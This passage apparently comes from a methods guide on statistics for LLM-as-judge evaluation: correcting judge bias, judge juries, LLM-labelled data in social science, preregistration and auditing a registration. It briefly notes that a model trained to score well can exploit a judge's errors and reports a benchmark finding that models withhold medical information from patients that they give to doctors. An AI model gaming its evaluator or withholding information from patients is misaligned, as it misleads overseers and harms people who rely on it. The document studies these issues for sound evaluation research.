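The judge agrees with the experts on 344 of the 400 explanations (86%), which gives a kappa of 0.69. Many researchers would call this "substantial agreement" and report the judge's pass rate of 70%, which is 8 points higher than the experts' 62%. The judge wrongly passed 11% of the explanations and wrongly failed 3%, so its mistakes raise the pass rate overall. If it had made 28 mistakes of each kind, agreement would still have been 86%, but its pass rate would have matched the experts'. Having the judge score more explanations would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

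A biased judge can also make two equally good methods look different. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many comparisons with no real difference and ran standard tests on the judge's raw scores. The tests should have reported a difference only 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale, they were wrong most often when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the error rate, but in one case a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time. This is probably because random mistakes hide a small bias, so the same bias becomes statistically significant when the judge makes fewer of them. The rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they don't show how many published findings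 are false.

### Order, length and other biases

Automated judges often err in one direction because they respond to features unrelated to quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for up to twelve such biases. They took pairs of replies in which people preferred one, changed an irrelevant feature to favour the other, and counted how often a judge that had chosen the better reply switched to the worse one.

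Putting the worse reply first made DeepSeek-R1 change its verdict in 7.9% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 45.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 52.8%. Averaged over all the biases, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times, so much of its 10.2% may be inconsistency rather than bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times.

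These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones do better but are still biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looks more attractive. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 11.7% to 14.7% of the verdicts from each of four much stronger MiniMax models.

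*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on answers whose quality the researchers controlled. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an elaborated answer to a plain one with equal content, though judges marked down obvious padding. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no preference for elaborated answers. But the researchers' fitted model implies that Opus would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, based on a single set of 30 answers.

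A team can largely cancel order bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The loan team's judge grades one explanation at a time, so order can't affect it, but length and style can. The team can correct the pass rate even if it never finds out which of those two caused the 44 wrong passes.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Write J for the judge's verdict on an explanation and Y for the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any set of explanations:

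average of Y = average of J − average of (J − Y)

The average of J over the 10,000 explanations is 0.70. The experts haven't labelled those explanations, so the average of J − Y has to be estimated from the random sample of 400. J − Y is 1 when the judge wrongly passes an explanation, −1 when it wrongly fails one and 0 otherwise, so its average in the sample is 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.08. The corrected pass rate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, or 62%.

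This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, if the labelled explanations are a random sample. But it estimates what the experts would have decided, so if they share the judge's bias towards fluent prose, the correction won't remove it. The method also assumes that each explanation has a single correct label, which isn't true of contested qualities.

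The uncertainty has two parts, one from the judge's average and one from its average error:

variance = (variance of J) / 10,000 + (variance of J − Y) / 400

The variance of J is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance of J − Y is 0.11 + 0.03 − 0.08² = 0.1336. Dividing each variance by its sample size and adding the results gives 0.000355, and 1.96 times the square root of that is a margin of error of ±3.7 points. With the 400 expert labels alone, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or ±4.8 points. Experts would have to label about 660 explanations to reach ±3.7 points without the judge.

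The correction narrows the interval because the judge's errors have a lower variance than the human labels (0.134 against 0.236). A worse judge can widen it. One that wrongly passed 20% and wrongly failed 12% would give the same 62% estimate, but with a margin of error of 5.6 points, so the team would do better to use the human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids that problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

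estimate = experts' average on the 400 + λ × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 400)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.71, which shrinks the margin slightly to 3.5 points. The estimate stays at 62% because the judge passed 70% of both sets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, no standard method can get a narrower interval from the same data without further assumptions.

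### Working backwards from sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists had the same problem when they used an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease was. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases it clears. For the loan team's judge, sensitivity is the share of good explanations it passes, 236/248 = 0.952, and specificity is the share of bad ones it fails, 108/152 = 0.711.

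If θ is the true share of good explanations, the judge passes some good ones and some bad ones:

judge's pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.70 + 0.711 − 1) / (0.952 + 0.711 − 1) = 0.411 / 0.663, or 62% again. The two methods agree exactly here because the judge passed 70% of both sets.

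However, the margin of error is 5.0 points, which is wider than with the experts' labels alone. This is because the estimate is divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, even the simple prediction-powered estimate is at least as precise as Rogan and Gladen's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85%, even with an unlimited number of judged items. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

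Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan and Gladen's method, because it can survive a change in the mix of items. Suppose the bank changes its software and only 30% of the new explanations are good. The team reuses its old labels to correct the judge's new pass rate:

| Situation | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Subtracting the old average error | Rogan-Gladen with the old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
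| Original explanations | 62% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer good ones, judge equally strict | 30% | 49% | 41% | 30% |
| Fewer good ones, judge more lenient | 30% | 64% | 56% | 52% |

In the second row, the judge still passes 95% of good explanations and 29% of bad ones. But there are now more bad ones for it to pass wrongly, so its average error is larger than 8 points and subtracting 8 isn't enough. Rogan and Gladen's method gets the right answer because its correction depends only on these two rates, which haven't changed.

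In the third row, the new bad explanations are more fluent, the judge passes half of them, and both corrections fail badly. The advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method therefore depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates on the new items as on the old ones, and those rates will often change if the judge responds to style.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which two automated judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen method, with one set of labels shared between the two models, widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma,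 so the shared labels misrepresented their accuracy on each model.

Separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to use. With one judge, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimates of 13 to 15 points were too large, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

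### How many labels a judge can save

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected study is worth. If the experts label m of N items and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs, then:

effective number of labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

In the example, ρ² is 0.49, so the 400 human labels are as informative as about 760 would be without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes worth using when ρ² is about 0.4, which makes each label count as roughly one and a half. When ρ² is below 0.2, the gain is too small to matter.

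Judges often fall short of this on difficult material. Chen and colleagues took Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models and treated them as the truth. They treated a random tenth of the votes as known, 41 to 49 for each pair of models, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. They then built 90% intervals for the win rate, repeating the process with 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations, the intervals from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes alone would have given intervals only 24 to 26 points wide, so the corrections fixed the errors caused by using a judge but gave no reason to use one. Single votes by anonymous visitors are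 hard to predict, and the judgments of experts applying a clear criterion should be easier.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no better than the model it judges. This is often the case with new models.

The limit can be derived for a simple case. Every answer is right or wrong, the judge passes or fails each one, the labelled answers are a random sample, and the team wants to know the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gets 90% of answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if its only mistakes are failing right answers. It then passes 80% of answers, all correctly, and fails the other 20%, half of which are right. Knowing the verdict reduces the variance of the labels from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each label is worth 0.09/0.05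 = 1.8 labels without the judge. If the model and the judge both have accuracy θ, the same calculation gives 2θ, which can't exceed 2. A less accurate judge makes each label worth less, as long as it still beats guessing.

This limit doesn't apply to the loan team's judge, because its verdicts are right 86% of the time, while only 62% of the explanations are good. Checking whether an explanation contains something is easier than writing a good explanation. A team that uses last year's model to grade this year's model on hard mathematics can't count on that advantage.

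A very small sample may also include none of the judge's mistakes. If the experts label only 15 explanations, the chance of this is 10% (0.86^15). The simple correction is then zero, and the usual formula gives a narrow interval around the wrong answer of 70%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and refuses to calculate a correction with fewer than 15. If the judge agrees with every label, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each condition, one wrong pass and one wrong fail, so that the interval allows for mistakes the sample missed.

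### When comparisons can't reveal the bias

Collecting human labels is tedious, so some analysts try to remove a judge's bias without them. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's choices and add a term for length. But longer replies may win partly because they are more complete, as with Arena's visitors. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate an automated judge's bias toward length from real differences in quality.

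In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b are:

(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (length of a − length of b) + k

Here c is the judge's bias towards longer answers and k is its bias towards the answer shown first. Suppose k is zero and the judge prefers a long explanation to a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. The long one may be better by 1 unit, with c equal to zero, or the two may be equally good, with the judge adding 1 unit for the extra length. Comparing them with other explanations doesn't show which is true, because each of those also has an unknown quality and a fixed length. For any number d, we can add d × length to every answer's quality and subtract d from c, and every predicted choice stays the same.

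The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every assumed value of c fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. A team can detect order bias, however, by showing the same two answers in both orders and seeing what changes.

Software will produce a "debiased" ranking if the analyst adds an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. On one part of LLMBar, where longer answers were seldom better, a correction for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%, though the researchers fitted the correction to those same labels. But on SummEval, a collection of summaries, human scores rose with length. After a correction for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

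Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. If the team can write the same content in a short and a long version, the judge's choices between the two show its bias toward length, provided the extra words add nothing. Otherwise, the team can label a few pairs and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests with ten labelled pairs, this rule never applied a harmful correction, but it applied a helpful one only 34% of the time. With 40 pairs, that rose to 59%.

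The loan team's 400 labels avoid the problem, because the average error includes every bias. But the labels correct only the average. The team knows that the judge wrongly passed about 1,100 of the 10,000 explanations, but not which ones. A developer who trains a model to score well can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Asking more judges

Averaging many human raters cancels their independent errors, and taking a majority vote among several automated judges does the same if their mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of three such judges is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%.

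Yang and colleagues tried this by asking the same model repeatedly. On LLMBar, juries of one, three and five calls to Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. These scores alone don't prove much, because a judge that is right less than half the time gains nothing from voting even if its mistakes are independent. The correlation between the errors of repeated calls is better evidence. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models.

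Their formula predicts that, with a correlation of 0.7, a jury of three judges that are each right 80% of the time will be right 80.5% of the time, and a jury of five 80.6%. Such predictions were typically within one percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points. Juries made up of different models also did worse than independence would predict, perhaps because the models learned from similar data and all received the same prompt.

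Letting judges debate changed more verdicts. When Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, accuracy on LLMBar rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final verdict. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and the researchers didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may come from later rounds replacing these default votes.

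A team will usually learn more from another hour of expert labelling than from more calls to its automated judges, unless it has measured how much the judges' errors overlap.

### Models in place of participants

Some researchers also want to replace the human participants in studies of explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five published studies to 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They tested whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people did, and didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

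A model can make large errors and still rank types of explanation correctly, if the errors are similar for each type. In one of the studies, which taught people about blood alcohol, participants got 63.6% of test questions right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither. A model that scored ten points higher in every group would still rank the three correctly. But if its score after causal explanations were another three points higher, it would rank them first. Models are therefore least reliable for comparing explanations that are almost equally good, which is when researchers most need a precise study.

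In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to try to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models produced dashboard rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had 95% intervals entirely above zero. With three options, a random ranking correlates positively half the time. The 14 models probably also share many of their errors, so they aren't 14 independent tests. Kenny and colleagues report that every model showed an overall positive trend across the five studies, with OpenAI and Qwen models generally closest to people. They recommend using models to complement user studies, not to replace them.

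The loan team could use such a model to narrow forty versions of B to five and then test those five on officers. The model's ranking is a proxy measure, so the team should first check it on versions that officers have already tried. If the model agrees with people on old, published types of explanation, that is weak evidence that it will agree with them on a new type.

### The order of work

1. Draw the items for labelling at random from the full set. If the experts choose the explanations that look interesting, or the team sends them only those the judge found difficult, the average error will describe the wrong items. To compare two methods, the team needs a random sample from each.
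2. Hide the judge's verdicts from the experts. If experts who could see them accepted half of the judge's mistakes, the measured errors would fall to 5.5% and 1.5%, and the corrected pass rate would be 66% instead of 62%.
3. Calculate the correction, however good the agreement looks. PPI++ is the best default when the labels come from the same pile as the rest. If someone used some of the labels to adjust the judge's prompt or to choose between judges, the correction needs different ones, because the judge will look better on those labels than it is.
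4. Report the interval, including the uncertainty from the labelled sample, together with the judge's raw pass rate, its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of labels. Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the judge and how much from the correction.
5. Measure the error again whenever the judge or the outputs change. If only the judge changes, the team can run the new one on the explanations the experts have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to choose or adjust it. If the explanations change, the experts have to label a new random sample, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new ones.

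## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Before the loan team could correct its automated judge, it had to choose one. Suppose it tries five prompts, four models and three thresholds for what counts as a pass. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to test whether B's explanations pass more often than A's. If B is no better than A and the 60 tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is:

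1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

So the team has about a 95% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist, and on average three of the 60 tests will show one. If it reports only the most impressive result, readers can't tell its paper from that of a team that ran only one test.

In practice the tests would be correlated because they use the same explanations and similar judges, so the team would have fewer separate chances of a lucky result. The table shows the risk, assuming that every pair of tests has the same correlation and that the test statistics are normally distributed.

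| Correlation between any two tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the risk is four times the stated 5%. The team could require a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which keeps the risk at or below 5% whatever the correlation. But readers can only ask for this if they know about all 60 tests, and a real difference would have to be much larger to pass.

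Analysis choices are the decisions about data, prompts, models, exclusions and tests that can change a result. They can mislead even a team that runs a single test. Suppose the team notices odd scores for very short explanations and drops those explanations before running its test. If other explanations had looked odd, it would have dropped those instead. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Because the data influenced which test the team ran, the 5% false-positive rate no longer holds.

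### Twenty-nine analyses of the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers.

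The teams had to decide, among other things, whether to adjust for a referee's strictness or a player's position. Their final analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. One team estimated that the darkest-skinned players had 11% lower odds of a red card than the lightest-skinned players, while another estimated that they had almost three times the odds. Of the 29 teams, 20 found a statistically significant effect.

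The teams' results differed even though the teams had commented on one another's methods before the final round. Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the differences. Some of the spread probably came from the wording of the question. "More likely" could mean the plain difference in red cards, which needs no control variables, or the difference between players who have the same position and foul equally often, which is closer to what people mean by discrimination. Two teams could each answer a different one of these questions correctly and get different results, so an analysis plan should begin by stating exactly what the analysis will estimate.

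### How a language model's labels change the findings

Researchers who use a language model to label their data must make further choices before the statistical analysis, such as which model and prompt to use. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as marking sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. From these tasks they drew 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis first with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task, and counted an error whenever the two conclusions differed.

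| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 32% | 5% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error is half the sum of the other three columns. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and it is not the share of published findings that are wrong. The conclusions from human labels are also estimates, so some of the disagreement near the 5% threshold is noise. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

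A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. The figure was 69.7% with only the seven best models. Some combination also reversed the difference for 68.3% of the hypotheses where human labels did show one.

Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. A few labeling mistakes can change a conclusion if they fall mostly in one of the two groups being compared. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, where false positives reached almost 70%.

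Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 combinations of remedies. Using 100 human labels and no model gave about 10% false positives, compared with 30% to 38% for mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections, related to those for automated judges, reduced false positives to about 5%, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error of about 20%, lower on average than any remedy that kept the model. Choosing the model that did best on the human labels helped by only about 4 points.

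They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they planned to run. This makes it much harder to search for a convenient result, but it does not reduce the ordinary errors in the table. A researcher who registers GPT-4o with one prompt and uses nothing else still faces an error rate of about 31%.

Experiments on the models themselves are just as sensitive to the researcher's choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the question, the treatment of outliers and a few other details. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models that agree and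 present them as a robustness check.

Readers usually can't reconstruct such choices from the paper. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a registered audit of papers that evaluate language models, found that only 18.4% of full texts reported the evaluation date. Of the full texts that evaluated reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether the reasoning mode was on.

### What to write down

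A pre-registration is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses and planned analysis, made before anyone has seen the results. Researchers usually deposit it in a public registry such as OSF Registries. When people judge or produce the outcome, the pre-registration should cover at least the eight items below. The entries use the example claim that method B helps users predict a model better than method A does.

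| Item | The loan team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Loan officers at our bank predict more of the model's decisions correctly with B's explanations than with A's. We would adopt B for a gain of 10 percentage points or more. |
| Instrument | An officer sees an application, the model's decision and an explanation, then predicts the decision on an altered copy. The score is the share of 20 predictions that match the model. We have frozen the model and both methods. |
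| Raters | Officers who review personal loans. After ten practice items, a computer assigns each to A or B at random. We do not tell them which method is ours. |
| Exclusions | Before assignment, we turn away anyone who fails the comprehension check twice. Afterwards we drop anyone who makes fewer than 15 predictions, and we also report the result with them included. |
| Sample size | 60 officers per method. Each gets 20 applications drawn at random from 300. We will not stop early or add officers after looking at the results. |
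| Primary test | A two-sided t-test at the 5% level that compares the officers' scores. We will label every other analysis exploratory. |
| Result against the claim | If the 95% interval for B's advantage lies above 0, the result supports the claim. If it ends below 10 points, B is not worth adopting. If it includes both 0 and 10, the study is inconclusive. |
| Deviations | We will list each change with its date and reason, say which results we had seen by then, and report the registered analysis beside the new one. |

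The seventh item is the easiest to leave out and the hardest to write after seeing the results. If the assumptions behind the team's power calculation hold, the interval will extend about 6.6 points on either side of the observed advantage. An advantage of 7 points would therefore support the claim, 5 would be inconclusive and 2 would count against adopting B. If the team saw a 2-point advantage before writing this item, it would be tempted to call the result promising. A colleague who prefers A could help write the item.

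For studies that use language models, Vaccaro proposes a registration template with extra fields. Researchers give the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt, and state how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. If a model scores the outcome, they register its version and prompt too. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because someone who picked the best of fifteen prompts has already done some searching.

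A plan can include decisions that depend on the data. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. This rule is as checkable as a fixed design because they wrote it before they knew the accuracy.

Words can also leave room for interpretation that code doesn't. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, registered a hash of their analysis code. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the code would give a different hash, so anyone with the file can check that it's the one they registered. They disclosed that they had already scored two recordings while writing the code.

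### Other ways to limit the choices

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result is, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal therefore can't reject the study for a dull result, as it still could if the study were only pre-registered. This suits a study whose null result would matter as much as a positive one. It also lets reviewers find a flaw while there is still time to fix it. However, the researchers must wait weeks or months before they can begin the study.

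Blind analysis helps when a team can't plan its analysis without seeing what the data look like. A colleague shuffles the labels marking which officers used A and which used B, and the team settles its exclusions and statistical model on the shuffled data. It can see that some officers answered in two seconds, but not whether removing them favours B. The colleague then restores the labels, and the team runs the final analysis once. This fails if the team can identify the method from the rest of the data, for example because B's explanations are always longer.

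With plenty of data, the team can explore one part and set the rest aside. It could try all 60 analyses on 5,000 explanations, pick the best and run that one on another 5,000. The chance of a false positive in the second half is then 5% again, however many analyses the team tried on the first. But if the team dislikes the result, adjusts the prompt and runs the analysis on the second half again, those data are no longer held out. Splitting a study of 120 officers would leave too few people in each half.

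When several choices are equally defensible, a multiverse analysis runs them all and reports the whole range of results. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that the organisers of the red card study recommend this to researchers who can't recruit 29 teams. Suppose 20 of the loan team's 60 tests are significant. Chance would produce three on average, but because the tests are correlated, it can produce many significant results at once. To account for this, the team can shuffle the A and B labels a thousand times, rerun all 60 tests after each shuffle and count the shuffles that give 20 or more significant results. If 80 do, the p-value for the whole set is 0.08.

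The value of a multiverse depends on which analyses it includes. A team can hide an unwelcome result among dozens of foolish variations, or leave out the analysis a critic would have chosen. The team should therefore register the list of analyses before seeing the results.

### Whether pre-registration works

Vaccaro cites three comparisons in which registered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. In one of them, which covered psychology papers, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

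Medicine shows a similar drop over time. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when investigators had to register their trials, only 2 (8%) did.

A rate of 96% is hard to believe, since psychologists would have to be right about nearly everything they test and have enough participants to show it. Selective reporting of some kind is the most likely cause. But neither comparison shows how much of the drop comes from registration itself. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and many of the registered reports were replications, which often test claims that were already in doubt. Journals also promised to publish those reports whatever the result, so the comparison can't separate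 the effect of the plan from that of the promise. In the heart trials, standard treatment improved over the same decades, which left new drugs less room to help.

Registration could also reduce the number of positive results without making findings more accurate, since a small registered study can easily miss a real effect. To show that it improves accuracy, researchers would have to compare registered and unregistered findings with the truth, or at least with large replications.

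*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) seemed to offer such evidence. It reported that four laboratories had used pre-registration, large samples and open materials to make 16 discoveries, and that 86% of their attempts to replicate them succeeded. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues had stated that they pre-registered their analyses, but they had not pre-registered the ones that supported the claim in the title. The editors also raised concerns that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data.

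The retracted paper's claim about the benefits of pre-registration came from an analysis that had not been pre-registered, which critics discovered by comparing the paper with its registration records. The retraction therefore doesn't show that pre-registration fails. Even without the retraction, the paper could not have settled whether pre-registration helps, because the project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. The evidence supports registration as a way to expose selective reporting, but it is much weaker on whether registration leads researchers to the right answer.

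### The argument over registering AI experiments

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue. The objections include that researchers might register hypotheses they have already tested, that the field might drift towards confirming safe ideas, and that people might register ideas just to claim them first. Vaccaro argues for registration and replies to six objections, some of which overlap with these.

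Horton and colleagues (2023) see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for good-looking results. She points out that researchers now commonly register meta-analyses, which are also inexpensive to rerun. She is right about the danger, but her claim that registration restrains researchers as expense once did doesn't hold for experiments they run privately before registering.

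This is why manipulation is the most serious objection. A researcher can run 60 versions in an afternoon, register the one that worked and run it again. Vaccaro's template asks for the history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, so a dishonest researcher would at least have to lie in writing. That may deter some people, but the lie would be very hard to detect. A stronger safeguard is to use some data that don't exist at the time of registration. An outsider could write new test questions after registration, or the researchers could commit to testing the next model a company releases.

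Others worry that registration would discourage the unplanned exploration behind many discoveries. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label it as exploratory, and that a surprising result is more convincing once a registered follow-up confirms it. This doesn't address what reviewers reward. If reviewers come to take "exploratory" to mean "weak", the drift that Søgaard and colleagues describe could still happen.

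Two of the objections have straightforward answers. Researchers can register an estimate with an interval or a measure of predictive accuracy just as well as a significance test, which answers the criticism that registration favours such tests. Critics are right that any single combination of model, prompt and settings is arbitrary, but researchers can register a multiverse of these choices instead, with a rule for combining the results.

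Finally, published code lets others repeat the analysis the researchers chose, but doesn't reveal the 59 they abandoned. Many AI researchers think publishing code is enough, since anyone can rerun an experiment that takes little compute. A sceptic could write and run the 59 abandoned analyses, but reviewers with a deadline seldom will.

Registration is most worthwhile when a study tests a definite claim that other people will act on. In early exploration, a complete log of the prompts and models tried would give readers most of the same information with less effort.

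### How to audit a registration

A registration protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) makes this easy by printing a table of what he registered and what he did. The benchmark tests whether language models withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors. Six models answered 60 clinical questions ten times each, giving 3,600 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, the main scorer, rated replies from 0 to 4 for how much harm their omissions could do.

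An auditor first checks the dates. Gringras deposited the plan before the main data collection, so it qualifies. The next step is to match each registered item with what happened. These are some of the differences:

| Registered | Done | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Score every reply from the main run and use no pilot data | Used 785 scores, 540 of them from a pilot | 69% of the scores come from data the plan excluded |
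| Test whether each model's omission score exceeds 0.5, using averages for each question and leaving out empty replies | Tested individual replies and gave empty ones the worst score | All six models pass, instead of five |
| Compare replies to patients and doctors separately for each model | Did so, and added a test that pools five models | Three of the five pass separately, and the added test gives p = 0.003 |
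| Revise the main scorer's instructions if its agreement with physicians has a kappa below 0.60 | Had physicians check a different judge | Nobody knows whether the main scorer would have passed |

For each difference, the auditor asks whether it could have helped the claim and whether the paper also gives the registered result. Both are true of the second row. Counting empty replies as the worst possible omission raised GPT-5.2's scores enough for it to pass. Gringras also reports its p-value under the registered analysis, which was 0.08.

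The first row is harder to assess, because the main scorer rated only 245 of the 3,600 replies from the main run, so nobody can calculate the registered result. The auditor can instead use scores from a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which cover the whole main run and also show that patients got less than doctors. The average gap was 0.22 points, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.36. Most of it came from one model, Llama 4, whose gap was 0.83, while the gap for Claude Opus was 0.06. The general finding therefore has better support than the claims about particular models.

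The auditor should also look for registered predictions that failed, since an author could drop an unregistered one without readers knowing. Gringras registered a prediction that models with more safety training would show a larger gap. The correlation across five models was 0.10, and he reports that the data don't support the prediction.

Deviations from a pre-registered plan can be legitimate, because plans contain mistakes and researchers should correct the ones they find. An auditor's job is much harder when researchers report only that they "pre-registered the study" and leave readers to find the deviations themselves.

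### When the registered instrument is invalid

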